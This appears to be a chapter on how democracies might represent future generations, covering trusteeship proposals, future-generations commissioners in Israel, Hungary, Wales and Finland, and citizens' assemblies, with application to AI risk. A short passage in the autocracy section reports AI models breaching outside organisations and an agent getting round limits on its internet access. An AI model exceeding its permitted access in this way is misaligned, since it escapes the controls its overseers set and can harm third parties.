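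Suppose a town of patient, well-informed voters can bury toxic waste in a pit that will hold for 150 years and then leak into the drinking water. The pit is cheap, and it won't harm the voters or their grandchildren. Longer terms of office or a more trustworthy regulator would not change their votes. For that, someone at the meeting would have to argue on behalf of the people who will drink the contaminated water.

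### Thompson's trustees

Thompson rejects reserving seats in the legislature for representatives of the future, because nobody can say how many seats the future should get and people alive today would have to fill them. Under one proposal, members of environmental groups would choose the representatives, which would give those members two votes and everyone else one. Under another, every citizen would cast a second vote for special representatives with the power to suspend laws, but the state would have to decide which parties really cared about the future. Thompson would rather admit that representatives of the future cannot have constituents in the normal sense.

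Treating future people as clients with interests, as a lawyer would, also faces a philosophical obstacle called the non-identity problem. Large policies change who is born. If a country burns its coal quickly, people move to different towns, meet different partners and have different children. Someone born under that policy in 2126 could not complain that it had made her worse off, because she would not have existed without it.

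Thompson avoids both difficulties with what he calls democratic trusteeship. Present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens keep control over their own collective decisions. In the less demanding version, each generation leaves the next with at least as much capacity for self-government as it has itself. Thompson adapts this from John Locke, who thought a person could take land for himself if he left "enough and as good" for others. In the more demanding version, each generation gives later ones as much control as it can without reducing its own.

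Thompson models his proposed trustees on the Roman tribunes, who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect the common people. The trustees would have weaker powers. They could temporarily stop a law that seriously threatened future citizens' democratic capacities, but a court would have to review the challenge. They could also make the government justify any such threat in a "posterity impact statement", and publish a yearly account of whether citizens were gaining or losing control over public bodies. Thompson offers these powers as speculation.

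A trustee of the democratic process is a natural defence against lock-in, but it suits other harms less well. It might have no grounds to act beforehand against an engineered disease that would kill a tenth of the population but leave parliament and the courts working normally.

### John and MacAskill's four institutions

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill want governments to serve future people's interests in general. They argue that future people matter as much as present ones and will probably outnumber them by thousands or millions to one. They think politicians neglect the future partly out of ignorance, partly because they don't care enough, and partly because their institutions reward quick results. The paper therefore proposes several reforms with different functions.

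Research institutes inside government would supply information about long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

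Posterity impact statements would make politicians answerable for the later effects of their laws. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish a forecast of those effects, which opponents could attack. In a tougher version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A British bill of 2020 would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead, but Parliament did not pass it.

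John and MacAskill also propose permanent assemblies of citizens, chosen by lot, who would advise the government free from elections and party discipline. Their most radical idea is an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. No bill could become law without its consent. Its members would also be chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts among them, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

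The pension scheme is ingenious but handles extinction risk from AI poorly. It would reward a member who accepted a small risk of human extinction in return for faster growth, because she would collect a generous pension in every future where humanity survived. John and MacAskill acknowledge that the whole proposal is speculative and recommend starting with modest reforms, which the next government is less likely to repeal.

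### Offices that governments have tried

Several countries have set up bodies of this kind. They differ most in whether they can get in the government's way.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Commissioner within parliament | Commissioner elected by parliament | Commissioner under the 2015 Act | Committee of members of parliament |
| Information | Documents from most state bodies | Investigations of complaints | Reviews of public bodies | Hearings and commissioned research |
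| Delay | Time to prepare an opinion on a bill | Could call for a halt to damaging activity | None | None |
| Advice | Opinions attached to bills | Opinions on draft laws | Recommendations that need a reply | Response to the government's report on the future |
| Court cases | No | Yes | No | No |
| Resources | Its own line in parliament's budget | About 40 staff at first | About 20 staff and £1.5 million a year | 17 members and a small secretariat |
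| Fate | Ended in 2006 | Became a deputy's post in 2012 | Still operating | Operating since 1993 |

In Israel, the law gave the commissioner a role in the ordinary work of parliament. Under the text in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), officials had to send him every bill. If he thought one mattered to future generations, the committee in charge had to invite him to its debate and allow him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. Members received a summary of that opinion with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, local councils and state enterprises. Shlomo Shoham, a judge, was the only person to hold the post. He worked on bills about the Mediterranean coast and sustainable development, and sat on the committee that designed a compulsory pension law.

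Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) describe Shoham's influence over bills as an effective veto in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*. That seems too strong, because his listed powers covered advice, reports and information but did not include blocking a bill. He could delay a bill by asking for more time, but *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, 2017) quotes him as saying that he rarely did so, and only behind the scenes, because delay antagonised everyone.

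When Shoham's five-year term ended, the Knesset did not appoint a successor. Members complained about the commission's cost and how much authority it had to interfere in their work. One objected that it did not separate facts from moral judgements, and so took over the legislators' role. Shoham saw this as an advantage, and told a Knesset committee that parliament's research centre could only provide information, whereas the law required his office to take a position.

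Hungary's commissioner had stronger powers. The campaign group Protect the Future lobbied for the office with help from the country's president, according to Converge, a European research project. Parliament created the office in 2007 and, after three failed votes, elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp the following summer. He investigated complaints about threats to the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and could go to court or call on polluters to stop. Jones and colleagues count more than 200 substantive cases a year. In his first report (Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, 2010), Fülöp admitted that his statements were not binding but said that he had persuaded local councils, resolved some environmental conflicts and changed draft bills.

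The right-wing Fidesz party came to power in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. In January 2012 a single ombudsman replaced Hungary's separate commissioners, and Fülöp became one of the deputies, with a smaller budget and far weaker powers. He left in August 2012, about four years into a term that the magazine Solutions had described as six years long.

The deputy's post still exists, and its holder can comment on draft laws. In 2017 parliament elected Gyula Bándi to it by 178 votes to 5 (Daily News Hungary, *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*). Such a large majority could mean that politicians of all parties respect the office, or that it no longer worries any of them. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, views the present arrangement favourably and thinks it influences environmental protection in Hungary.

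Finland's Committee for the Future consists of 17 members of parliament, who represent the parties in proportion to their seats. Every four years the government publishes a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee writes parliament's response. Otherwise it chooses its own subjects. It has no power to intervene. Jones and colleagues find that it has influenced parliament's agenda and that governments have tended to adopt its responses, although a government may readily adopt proposals that require it to do little.

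### Why some offices fell and others lasted

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians tend to reject offices that receive too much power too early. The offices in Israel and Hungary could obstruct ministers and companies, and neither lasted more than about five years in its original form. Finland's committee cannot obstruct anyone and has lasted for more than three decades. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an office strong enough to protect future people may not survive, while one that politicians tolerate may achieve little. They recommend starting with weak bodies and building support for stronger ones. In *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) suggests a compromise in which an office could propose laws but not delay or block them.

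There are too few cases to establish the rule, and some don't fit it. The Office of Technology Assessment had no power to obstruct anyone, yet Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission only gave advice and monitored departments, but the government abolished it soon after the 2010 election. Jones and colleagues think its criticism of ministers probably contributed and its lack of a statute made it easy to remove. Hungary's new constitution also demoted commissioners who had nothing to do with future generations.

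Finland's committee may have survived because its members come from every party and include people who would have to vote for its abolition. An expert commissioner has no such natural allies. Jones and colleagues also count longevity as a sign of success, since a body can't represent future generations after it is abolished. But judging by longevity makes a harmless body look better than it is. Shoham's commission might have done more good in five years than a quiet committee does in thirty, though nobody has measured the good done by either.

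### The Welsh Act and the motorway

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 originally required 44 public bodies, including the Welsh government, to set long-term objectives and consider how their decisions would affect people's ability to meet their needs in the future. A commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their work. Jones and colleagues write that the bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations, but the Act lets a body refuse if it has a good reason or prefers another way of reaching the same objective.

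The best-known decision in which the Act played a part concerned the M4 motorway. The Welsh government wanted to relieve congestion around Newport by building about 14 miles of new motorway across the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland, for roughly £1.6 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, told a public inquiry that the scheme was inconsistent with the Act, but the government argued that it complied. In 2018 Howe published an alternative plan that would have spent the money on public transport, walking and cycling.

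The inspector who ran the inquiry recommended building the road, but in June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, refused. He said the government could not justify the cost, and that he would have rejected the road even if it had been affordable, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the environmental damage.

The Act does not deserve all the credit for the decision, which the change of leader and the rising cost could explain on their own. It had been in force for more than two years when Drakeford took office, and the government had promoted the road under his predecessor, Carwyn Jones. But the Act did give a public official the standing to oppose her own government's largest building project and the staff to work out an alternative. It also meant that ministers had to defend the road as good for later generations, which they might not otherwise have done.

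In 2023 the Welsh government reviewed 59 other road schemes and allowed only 15 to go ahead. But ministers could have already disliked new roads and used the Act to justify rejecting them. So far, opponents of a decision have not been able to rely on the Act in court. When campaigners tried to use it to stop a council from closing a school, a High Court judge rejected their challenge, describing the Act's duties as general and aspirational.

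The most recent official reviews date from April 2025. *No Time to Lose*, by the Auditor General for Wales, found that the Act had influenced some of what public bodies did but was not driving the system-wide change it was intended to bring about. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, used his own report to ask ministers to protect money for prevention, which suggests that ten years of legal duties had not stopped Welsh budgets from favouring urgent needs over preparedness.

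### Europe and the United Nations

In December 2024 Glenn Micallef of Malta became the first European commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness. His portfolio also covers youth, culture and sport. As a member of the Commission, the EU's executive, he cannot act as its independent critic. In November 2025 a panel of 150 randomly selected citizens gave him 24 recommendations for the EU's first strategy on intergenerational fairness, which the Commission planned to publish in 2026.

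The United Nations has long discussed creating a guardian for future generations. Thompson noted in 2010 that member states had always blocked formal proposals for one. The Secretary-General returned to the question in *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013). In September 2024 member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which isn't legally binding. In it they took note of a proposal for a special envoy but did not create the post, and they agreed to review their progress in 2028.

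Member states adopted a Global Digital Compact at the same summit, and the compact led the General Assembly to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel assesses evidence about AI's risks and benefits but has no particular duty to speak for future people. The UN has not given anyone the job of connecting the panel's work to its declaration about future generations.

### What such an office could do about AI

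The existing bodies have said little about catastrophic AI risk. In her main report of 2020, Howe discussed automation mostly in relation to jobs and skills. Finland's committee has done more. In 2018 it published a study of 100 technologies that might transform Finnish society, many of them forms of AI. In 2021 its members questioned GPT-3, an early language model, at a hearing about the UN's development goals. Parliamentary committees on the future from several countries discussed AI and democracy at a meeting in Uruguay in 2023. This work has probably made legislators better informed, but it has not restricted what any developer may do.

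Their jurisdiction is part of the reason. The Welsh commissioner oversees devolved public bodies, none of which regulates frontier developers. The government in London is responsible for national security, telecommunications and product safety. Finland can make more of its own decisions, but the EU's AI Act sets the main rules for developers, so the committee would have to influence the Finnish government's position in Brussels. Neither body has authority over the American and Chinese companies that make the largest models.

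Expertise is also scarce. An office of 20 people that already covers health, transport, farming and housing cannot employ many people who understand how to test a frontier model. Hungarian law required the commissioner to be a lawyer with experience of environmental or conservation law, which suited pollution cases but would be little help with AI. Jones and colleagues recommend that any new body have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology. Of the institutions they studied, only Israel's came close, because the notes to its law mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other technologies.

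These bodies also work slowly. The Welsh commissioner's main report comes out every five years, and the Finnish government's every four. GPT-3 appeared within weeks of the 2020 Welsh report, and ChatGPT had been available for more than two years when the next one came out. A commissioner who wanted to influence decisions about frontier models would have to comment on each bill as it appeared, as Shoham did.

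A commissioner could be more useful where the government buys AI. In the earlier example, a minister installs a system to decide welfare claims and lets most of the experienced caseworkers go. An official with the Israeli commissioner's powers could obtain the contract, ask how a later government would change or switch off the system, and attach her findings to the relevant bill. This would be a modest version of Thompson's trusteeship. A small office could probably manage it, because the work would not require forecasting the arrival of superintelligence or testing a model for dangerous abilities.

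A commissioner's power to demand documents would work less well for the uses of AI that most threaten lock-in. Israeli law let a minister withhold documents if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety. Most governments would want a similar exception, and it would cover much of what a commissioner needed to know about AI in the army, the police and the intelligence services. The commissioner would need security clearance or a way to report privately to a cross-party committee of legislators.

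### Speaking for people who cannot reply

A member of parliament can claim to speak for her constituents because they elected her and can vote her out. People not yet born can do neither, so critics ask what entitles anyone to speak for them. Thompson accepts that nobody can fix this lack of accountability. He also considers it a weakness of expert commissions that their members do not resemble the ordinary citizens they represent.

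One reply is that the law already lets people speak for those who cannot choose a representative. A court can appoint a guardian for a baby, and the guardian's authority comes from the duties of the role rather than the baby's consent. Thompson similarly suggests that the requirements of a role can stand in for future citizens, since people often come to care about whatever their job requires them to defend. But a judge can see whether the baby is healthy, and the child may eventually complain about the guardian, whereas nobody can check on people in the twenty-second century.

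In *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, a draft conference paper, Emmelhainz argues that a decision is partly illegitimate if the people who made it ignored its effects on future generations. On this view, experts who speak for future people make democracy more complete. The argument is a good answer to the claim that leaving future people out is neutral, because legislators already make decisions for them without their consent. But it doesn't show that any particular expert has understood what future people need.

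Two honest commissioners for future generations could easily disagree about AI. One might want to halt a powerful model because it could help somebody engineer a pandemic, while another might want to release it sooner because it could help cure diseases that would otherwise afflict people for centuries. Future people cannot settle the argument, and Fodor (2013), in *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, found that four such offices had not precisely defined which future generations they represented. A commissioner thinking of today's children might favour rapid growth, while one thinking of the year 2300 might worry mainly about lock-in.

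The objection is therefore strong against a veto. A commissioner who blocked a law would be imposing her own opinion on elected politicians, and no one could show that the future people she claimed to represent shared it. The objection is much weaker against an office that only gives advice, because legislators can reject the advice, and an elected parliament can authorise someone to give it even though the unborn cannot. Thompson's trustees fall between the two, since they could delay a law but would need a court to overrule the legislature.

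### Who would get the job

Many people qualified to be a commissioner for long-term AI risk have worked for AI companies, and others have relied on a few donors. Brown Political Review's *Governing for the Future, Paying in the Present*, an opinion article in a student magazine, warns that long-term AI policy shifts decisions towards a well-funded elite and away from people with more immediate needs. RAND, a research organisation that helped shape President Biden's order on AI, received $15 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also paid for advisers in Congress. A new commissioner's office could give people from the same circle an official title and a budget.

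The article describes influence that these people gained without any such office. An adviser paid by a foundation can work quietly with a senator, whereas a commissioner would publish her opinions under her own name and answer questions about them in parliament. That openness is an advantage, but appointing a commissioner would not remove the private advisers.

Parliaments can also make it harder for one group to control the appointment. In Israel, a committee of three legislators and three academics had to recommend at least two candidates, each with the support of four members. The law excluded anyone who had been active in party politics during the previous two years. Hungary required a two-thirds vote in parliament and barred candidates with conflicting business interests. For AI, a legislature would probably want to extend such rules to candidates who have recently worked for a developer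 or who have received grants from foundations with a strong view about AI risk, though stricter rules would leave fewer qualified candidates.

The complaint that concern for the future harms people alive today applies to some proposals more than others. Howe's alternative to the motorway would have immediately improved buses and trains for people without cars, and a requirement that officials be able to correct a welfare system would help present claimants too. A commissioner who wanted to delay a medical AI system for the sake of people in 2200 would be asking present patients to sacrifice. She should have to persuade their representatives, and perhaps the patients themselves.

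## The case for better democratic deliberation

A commissioner for future generations has to guess what later people will need, and nobody can check the guess. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Graham Smith would rather have large, varied groups of citizens debate the question. They accept that elected governments often neglect the future, but they don't think democracies have to be short-sighted, and they think giving the public less control would be the wrong response.

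In *Future Publics*, MacKenzie (2013) separates the charge of short-termism into five arguments, each based on a different cause: short electoral cycles, short-sighted citizens, powerful companies with short-term interests, problems too complex for voters, and the absence of future people. He replies that all five treat democracy as little more than elections and people's preferences as settled before politics begins. If discussion changes what people want, a poll only shows what they wanted before they discussed it.

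Smith (2023), in *Deepening Democracy for the Long Term*, argues that people rarely think far ahead in everyday decisions but may do so at an event designed to make them consider the future. In *Can Democracy Safeguard the Future?*, he writes that democracies "repeatedly fail to safeguard the future". He differs from many critics mainly over the remedy, because he thinks most proposed institutions leave that task to the existing political class.

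### Sheep and wastepaper baskets

MacKenzie's argument from error is that long-run policy rests on forecasts, many of which will be wrong, so a government needs to hear from people who can see that a policy is failing. Leaders of a closed hierarchy have strong reasons to deny failure, and nothing forces them to listen. MacKenzie cites the economist Kenneth Boulding, who compared a hierarchy to a series of wastepaper baskets where most of the useful information ends up.

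He takes an example from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in north-west England. Radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated their land. Government scientists said that the contamination would sink into the soil and that fresh grass would be clean, but they had misjudged the local soil. When the scientists also fenced in sheep for an experiment, the farmers warned that the sheep would not thrive, and the scientists eventually had to abandon the experiment for that reason.

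Britain was a democracy in 1986, so the story is stronger evidence against closed bureaucracies than against autocracies. It is a useful warning to anyone designing an independent AI agency, whose staff might understand a model very well but know little about how nurses use it on a night shift.

The argument is weaker for catastrophes. Officials could learn from the farmers because the farmers and their sheep were still there. Nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction, and a regime that used AI to silence its critics would stop people from correcting many other mistakes. For these dangers, open criticism has to come early, for example from an employee who tells the public that her company's safety test was too easy.

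### Why insincere arguments may help

Barnfield's experiment on saving lives after one's own death suggested that citizens already have some long-run concerns. MacKenzie's explanation is that people belong to families, religions and nations that will outlast them, and may make sacrifices for later members. Smith adds that different social groups will notice different ways in which future people could suffer. Since future people can't be consulted, he recommends consulting as wide a range of living people as possible.

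Deliberation can turn these concerns into pressure. Suppose the town with the cheap waste pit debates it at a public meeting. A resident who says she wants the pit because it will keep her taxes low persuades nobody else. Her neighbour may only want to keep lorries off his street, but when he points out that the pit will poison the water in 150 years, she has to explain why that would be acceptable.

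MacKenzie thinks politicians and citizens will compete to speak for future generations, because most people see those generations as innocent and vulnerable. Some speakers may come to believe what they say, an effect the philosopher Jon Elster called the civilising force of hypocrisy. Robert Goodin adds that people who expect to defend themselves in public think about other people's objections in advance.

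MacKenzie acknowledges that deliberation can fail if people don't know about a decision's long-run effects, or if everyone present would gain by ignoring them. In debates about AI, people on both sides can also sincerely claim to speak for the future, as two honest commissioners could. Deliberation makes both sides give reasons, but it doesn't ensure that the side with the better reasons wins.

MacKenzie also argues that deliberation makes policies last, because a new government must explain any reversal to people who supported the policy and have already made sacrifices for it. Biden's executive order on AI had little of this protection, since Congress never debated and passed it. Colorado's legislature did pass its AI law, but replaced it before companies had to comply. If MacKenzie is right, an AI rule is most vulnerable after it passes but before it takes effect. MacKenzie's account relies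 on voters to punish politicians who abandon a policy, whereas Jacobs's conditions for long-term investment include some safety from punishment at the next election.

### Do autocracies do better?

If elections were the main cause of short-sightedness, governments without them should handle long-run problems better. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. China's famine of 1958–61 killed roughly 30 million people. Local officials exaggerated their harvests so much that the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did, which is the failure MacKenzie expects of hierarchies.

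Sen also pointed out that democratic India avoided famine but tolerated widespread chronic hunger. Journalists can photograph a famine, but slow malnutrition seldom makes news. Democracy helped most with the visible emergency, which is roughly what critics of elections would predict.

Climate policy is a test with longer delays. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments to limit climate change, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. In a study of 144 countries between 1970 and 2011, Marina Povitkina found that more democratic countries emitted less carbon dioxide only where corruption was low.

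Democracies do better in broader comparisons. In *The Good Ancestor*, the philosopher Roman Krznaric used an index of how well countries provide for later generations, based on measures such as child mortality, carbon footprint and national saving. Democracies made up 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries, and autocracies made up 21 of the lowest 25. But most rich countries are democracies, and a rich country can more easily keep children alive and save money, so we can't tell from the index how much of the difference is due to elections.

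Autocracies may also perform worse than their official figures suggest. Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. None of these studies measures how well a government prevents a disaster that has never happened. They provide no good reason to think that autocrats would govern AI better than democracies, but they also don't show that democracies would govern it well.

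An autocracy can regulate AI quickly. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". This rule governs how AI behaves, but it also protects the ruling party's ideas from criticism, so it could contribute to lock-in.

AI developers are the other rivals to elected governments, and their record in 2026 was mixed. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a clear case of time inconsistency in an organisation that never faces an election. However, Anthropic did pause its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models breached outside organisations, according to its August post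 *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks that summer. In September it said it would pause most other work on its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. No legislature acted as fast, but the companies stopped after things had gone wrong, and each decided for itself when to start again.

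### Speaking as people of the future

MacKenzie's argument depends on someone in a deliberation raising the interests of future people. A group of Japanese researchers has tested giving someone that job. According to the Future Design Research Center, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo had the idea in 2012, when a dinner companion in Massachusetts remarked that Saijo's method for resolving social dilemmas left out future people. Another guest told him that the Iroquois considered important decisions from the standpoint of people seven generations ahead.

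The basic experiment is a game in which each group of three players represents one generation. A group can take a larger payment, which permanently reduces what later groups can earn, or a smaller one, which doesn't. Suppose the larger payment starts at 36, the smaller one is 27, and taking the larger one lowers all later payments by 9 (the numbers are invented). If four groups in a row take the larger payment, they receive 36, 27, 18 and 9, or 90 in total. If all four take the smaller one, they receive 108 in total, but the first group gets 9 less than it could have.

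*Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with groups of three players, in some of which one player had to speak for future generations. Groups had ten minutes to talk, according to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*. Of the groups with a player speaking for the future, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of the others. That is a large difference for such a small change, since this player had no veto and could only talk.

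Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tried a version for people playing alone. Players imagined themselves in the next generation, said what they would want the current one to do, and then made their real choice. This also made sustainable choices more common. The researchers have also used the method in workshops in the Japanese town of Yahaba, where some residents spoke for the present and others for people living there in 2060, and the two sides negotiated a plan.

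These results are encouraging, but much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams. Saijo co-wrote the original study, the one with single players, and *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021), which studied deliberation in the same dilemma. Instructing someone to speak for the future also hints at what the experimenters hope to see. The players knew exactly how much harm their choice would do, whereas people deciding whether to halt an AI model would be arguing about whether it was dangerous at all.

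### What happened to 149 proposals

The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate is the best-known attempt to use deliberation on a long-run problem. President Macron's government set it up after the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax. The government asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut France's emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They heard from experts with conflicting views and, after nine months of work, voted for 149 measures. Macron had promised to send their proposals to parliament, a referendum or regulators "without filter", and later committed to 146 of them, according to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*.

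Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the proposals and another 51 per cent in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and was more likely to act on detailed proposals. Smith chairs the network that published this study, so he is not a neutral judge. In its earlier and harsher *Climate law analysis*, the French consultancy Carbone 4 found that the government had taken up 18 measures as written, ignored 26 and adopted the rest only partly. In both counts, the government changed most of what it accepted.

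Neither count shows what France would have done without the convention. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, tried to find out what difference six European climate assemblies made, using official documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys. In France, about one recommendation in three changed a policy decision, though often in weakened form. Of the German, British, Austrian, Scottish and Berlin assemblies, three had no effect on decisions and two had very little. Griessler and Stack (2025), in *Do Climate Assemblies Make a Difference?*, are more positive, finding effects on policy in three of the four countries they compared. Their study was exploratory, however, and Pfeffer's test, that a recommendation must change the outcome, is hard to pass.

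The assemblies were more ambitious than their governments. Pfeffer and his co-authors judged that 67 per cent of the recommendations went beyond existing policy and that only one fell short of it. This fits MacKenzie's theory, since the members had time to think and did not have to win an election. But they had also been asked to propose solutions to climate change, so they were unlikely to recommend doing less.

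Changing the minds of the 150 people in a citizens' assembly doesn't change the minds of the wider electorate. In survey experiments in America and Germany, Pfeffer and his colleagues told people that various groups had endorsed a carbon tax. When the tax was costly to households, a citizens' assembly's endorsement raised support, but by no more than the government's or an environmental group's. Scientists were more persuasive than any of them. If a minister only wants to win public support for an AI safety law, a letter from scientists might work better than an assembly and would be far cheaper.

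### Citizens' panels on AI

Panels on AI have had less influence than the French convention. In the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data convened 11 people chosen to reflect the wider population. They questioned experts and recommended, among other things, a global AI body that would include citizens and developing countries. Nobody at the summit had to respond. Three years later, no such body existed and Britain still had no AI bill.

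Companies have run larger exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Researchers trained a model on the results and found it less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and about as capable. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3. The public therefore influenced how a widely used AI system behaved, which few assemblies have done. But the participants never met to discuss the principles, and Anthropic alone decided which ones to use.

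In the same year, Meta and a Stanford University laboratory brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to deliberate online about how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. But Meta did not invite the participants to decide whether it should build more powerful models or let anyone download them.

When Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, its government convened 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI in Europe. Negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could only advise on what came after it.

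None of these groups had to say how much catastrophic risk the public should accept, or who should be able to halt a dangerous model. They show that ordinary people can discuss AI usefully, but they do not yet show that deliberation would make governments manage AI's long-run dangers better.

### Who chooses the question

Meta's forum illustrates a general objection to deliberation, which is that whoever writes the question and picks the experts can influence the answer without interfering in the discussion. Citizens will probably recommend restrictions if a government asks them how to prevent AI from helping terrorists, but they may well recommend fewer if it asks how the country can benefit most from AI. Participants can also avoid the hardest subjects. The French convention arose from a revolt over a fuel tax, and Pfeffer notes that it left out carbon taxation.

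Choosing members by lot does not remove every bias either, because people can decline the invitation, and those who accept may have more interest in the subject or more free time. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) notes that some scholars question whether these assemblies can claim to represent the nation.

An AI assembly could reduce the problem by letting developers, their critics and several political parties choose the experts together, and by letting members rewrite the question. Pfeffer points out that a narrow question gives a government proposals it can use, while a broad one leaves room for ideas the organisers didn't expect or want.

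### The right to an answer

Politicians can also ignore what an assembly recommends. They have some reason to, since millions of voters elected them, while an assembly may be just 150 people chosen by lot. Smith concedes in Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assemblies are real utopias* that many assemblies have not had the effect on the political system he and others hoped for. Part of the problem, he says, is that people forget where ideas came from. Few people who discuss France's proposed €9 tax on plane tickets know that the convention suggested it.

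Ignoring an assembly can do harm. CAST finds that members sometimes say taking part made them more concerned about climate change, and that many become more supportive of deliberation, but a bad experience can leave them doubting whether assemblies influence policy. Pfeffer reports that trust in the political system rises when governments honour recommendations and falls when they don't. In France, critics complained so loudly about the missing proposals that the public came to see the most influential of the six assemblies as a failure.

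One remedy is a permanent citizens' body with a legal right to a response from parliament. The parliament of Ostbelgien, a German-speaking region of Belgium with about 80,000 people, created one in 2019. A council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, picks subjects for larger assemblies. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope* notes that the council also monitors what happens to the assemblies' recommendations. Parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. Letting citizens choose the subject also weakens the objection about framing.

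Ostbelgien is tiny, and it does not regulate AI developers. WRI's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* finds that climate assemblies have had more influence locally than nationally, so the model may not work as well in a large country. A government that must respond to recommendations can also still reject them. British ministers have to reply to the Climate Change Committee every year, but they have still delayed policies it wanted.

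A stronger assembly could delay or veto laws, and some reformers want one to replace the House of Lords. Pfeffer thinks giving assemblies more power could make a meaningful difference, but reports that most people don't want them to make decisions alone. Smith is also cautious. In *Let's talk about future*, he imagines a national Assembly for the Future, with people still arguing over whether its decisions should bind the government.

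### Nine months is a long time in AI

The French convention took nine months, and the resulting climate law took another fourteen. If the United States had started a similar process when Hugging Face disclosed its breach in July 2026, the citizens would have reported in spring 2027 and Congress would have passed a law in summer 2028. By then the models the citizens had studied would have been long out of date.

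Ordinary legislation is not much quicker, though. The EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal for an AI Act into law. Some questions about AI also stay relevant for longer than individual models do. Citizens could decide how much risk of mass death is acceptable in return for faster medical research, or what evidence should be enough to halt a model, without knowing which company will be ahead next year. An agency could then apply their answers to each new model.

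A standing assembly could respond faster than a new one because its members would already know the subject. After an incident like the July hacks, it could meet for a weekend and tell ministers whether the existing thresholds still seemed right. Companies would have a reason to court its members, so membership would need to rotate, perhaps with a third leaving every six months. The assembly should not make emergency decisions, because a dangerous model could spread in less time than it takes to gather 100 people.

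Deliberation may help prevent lock-in less through its particular recommendations than by getting people into the habit of demanding reasons. Smith, building on Thompson's idea of trusteeship, argues that a participatory democracy is itself worth passing on to later generations. A government that wanted to use AI to entrench itself would probably not convene an assembly to discuss the plan. But if the law fixed the assembly's meetings in advance, the government would have to cancel one to avoid the discussion, and people would notice.
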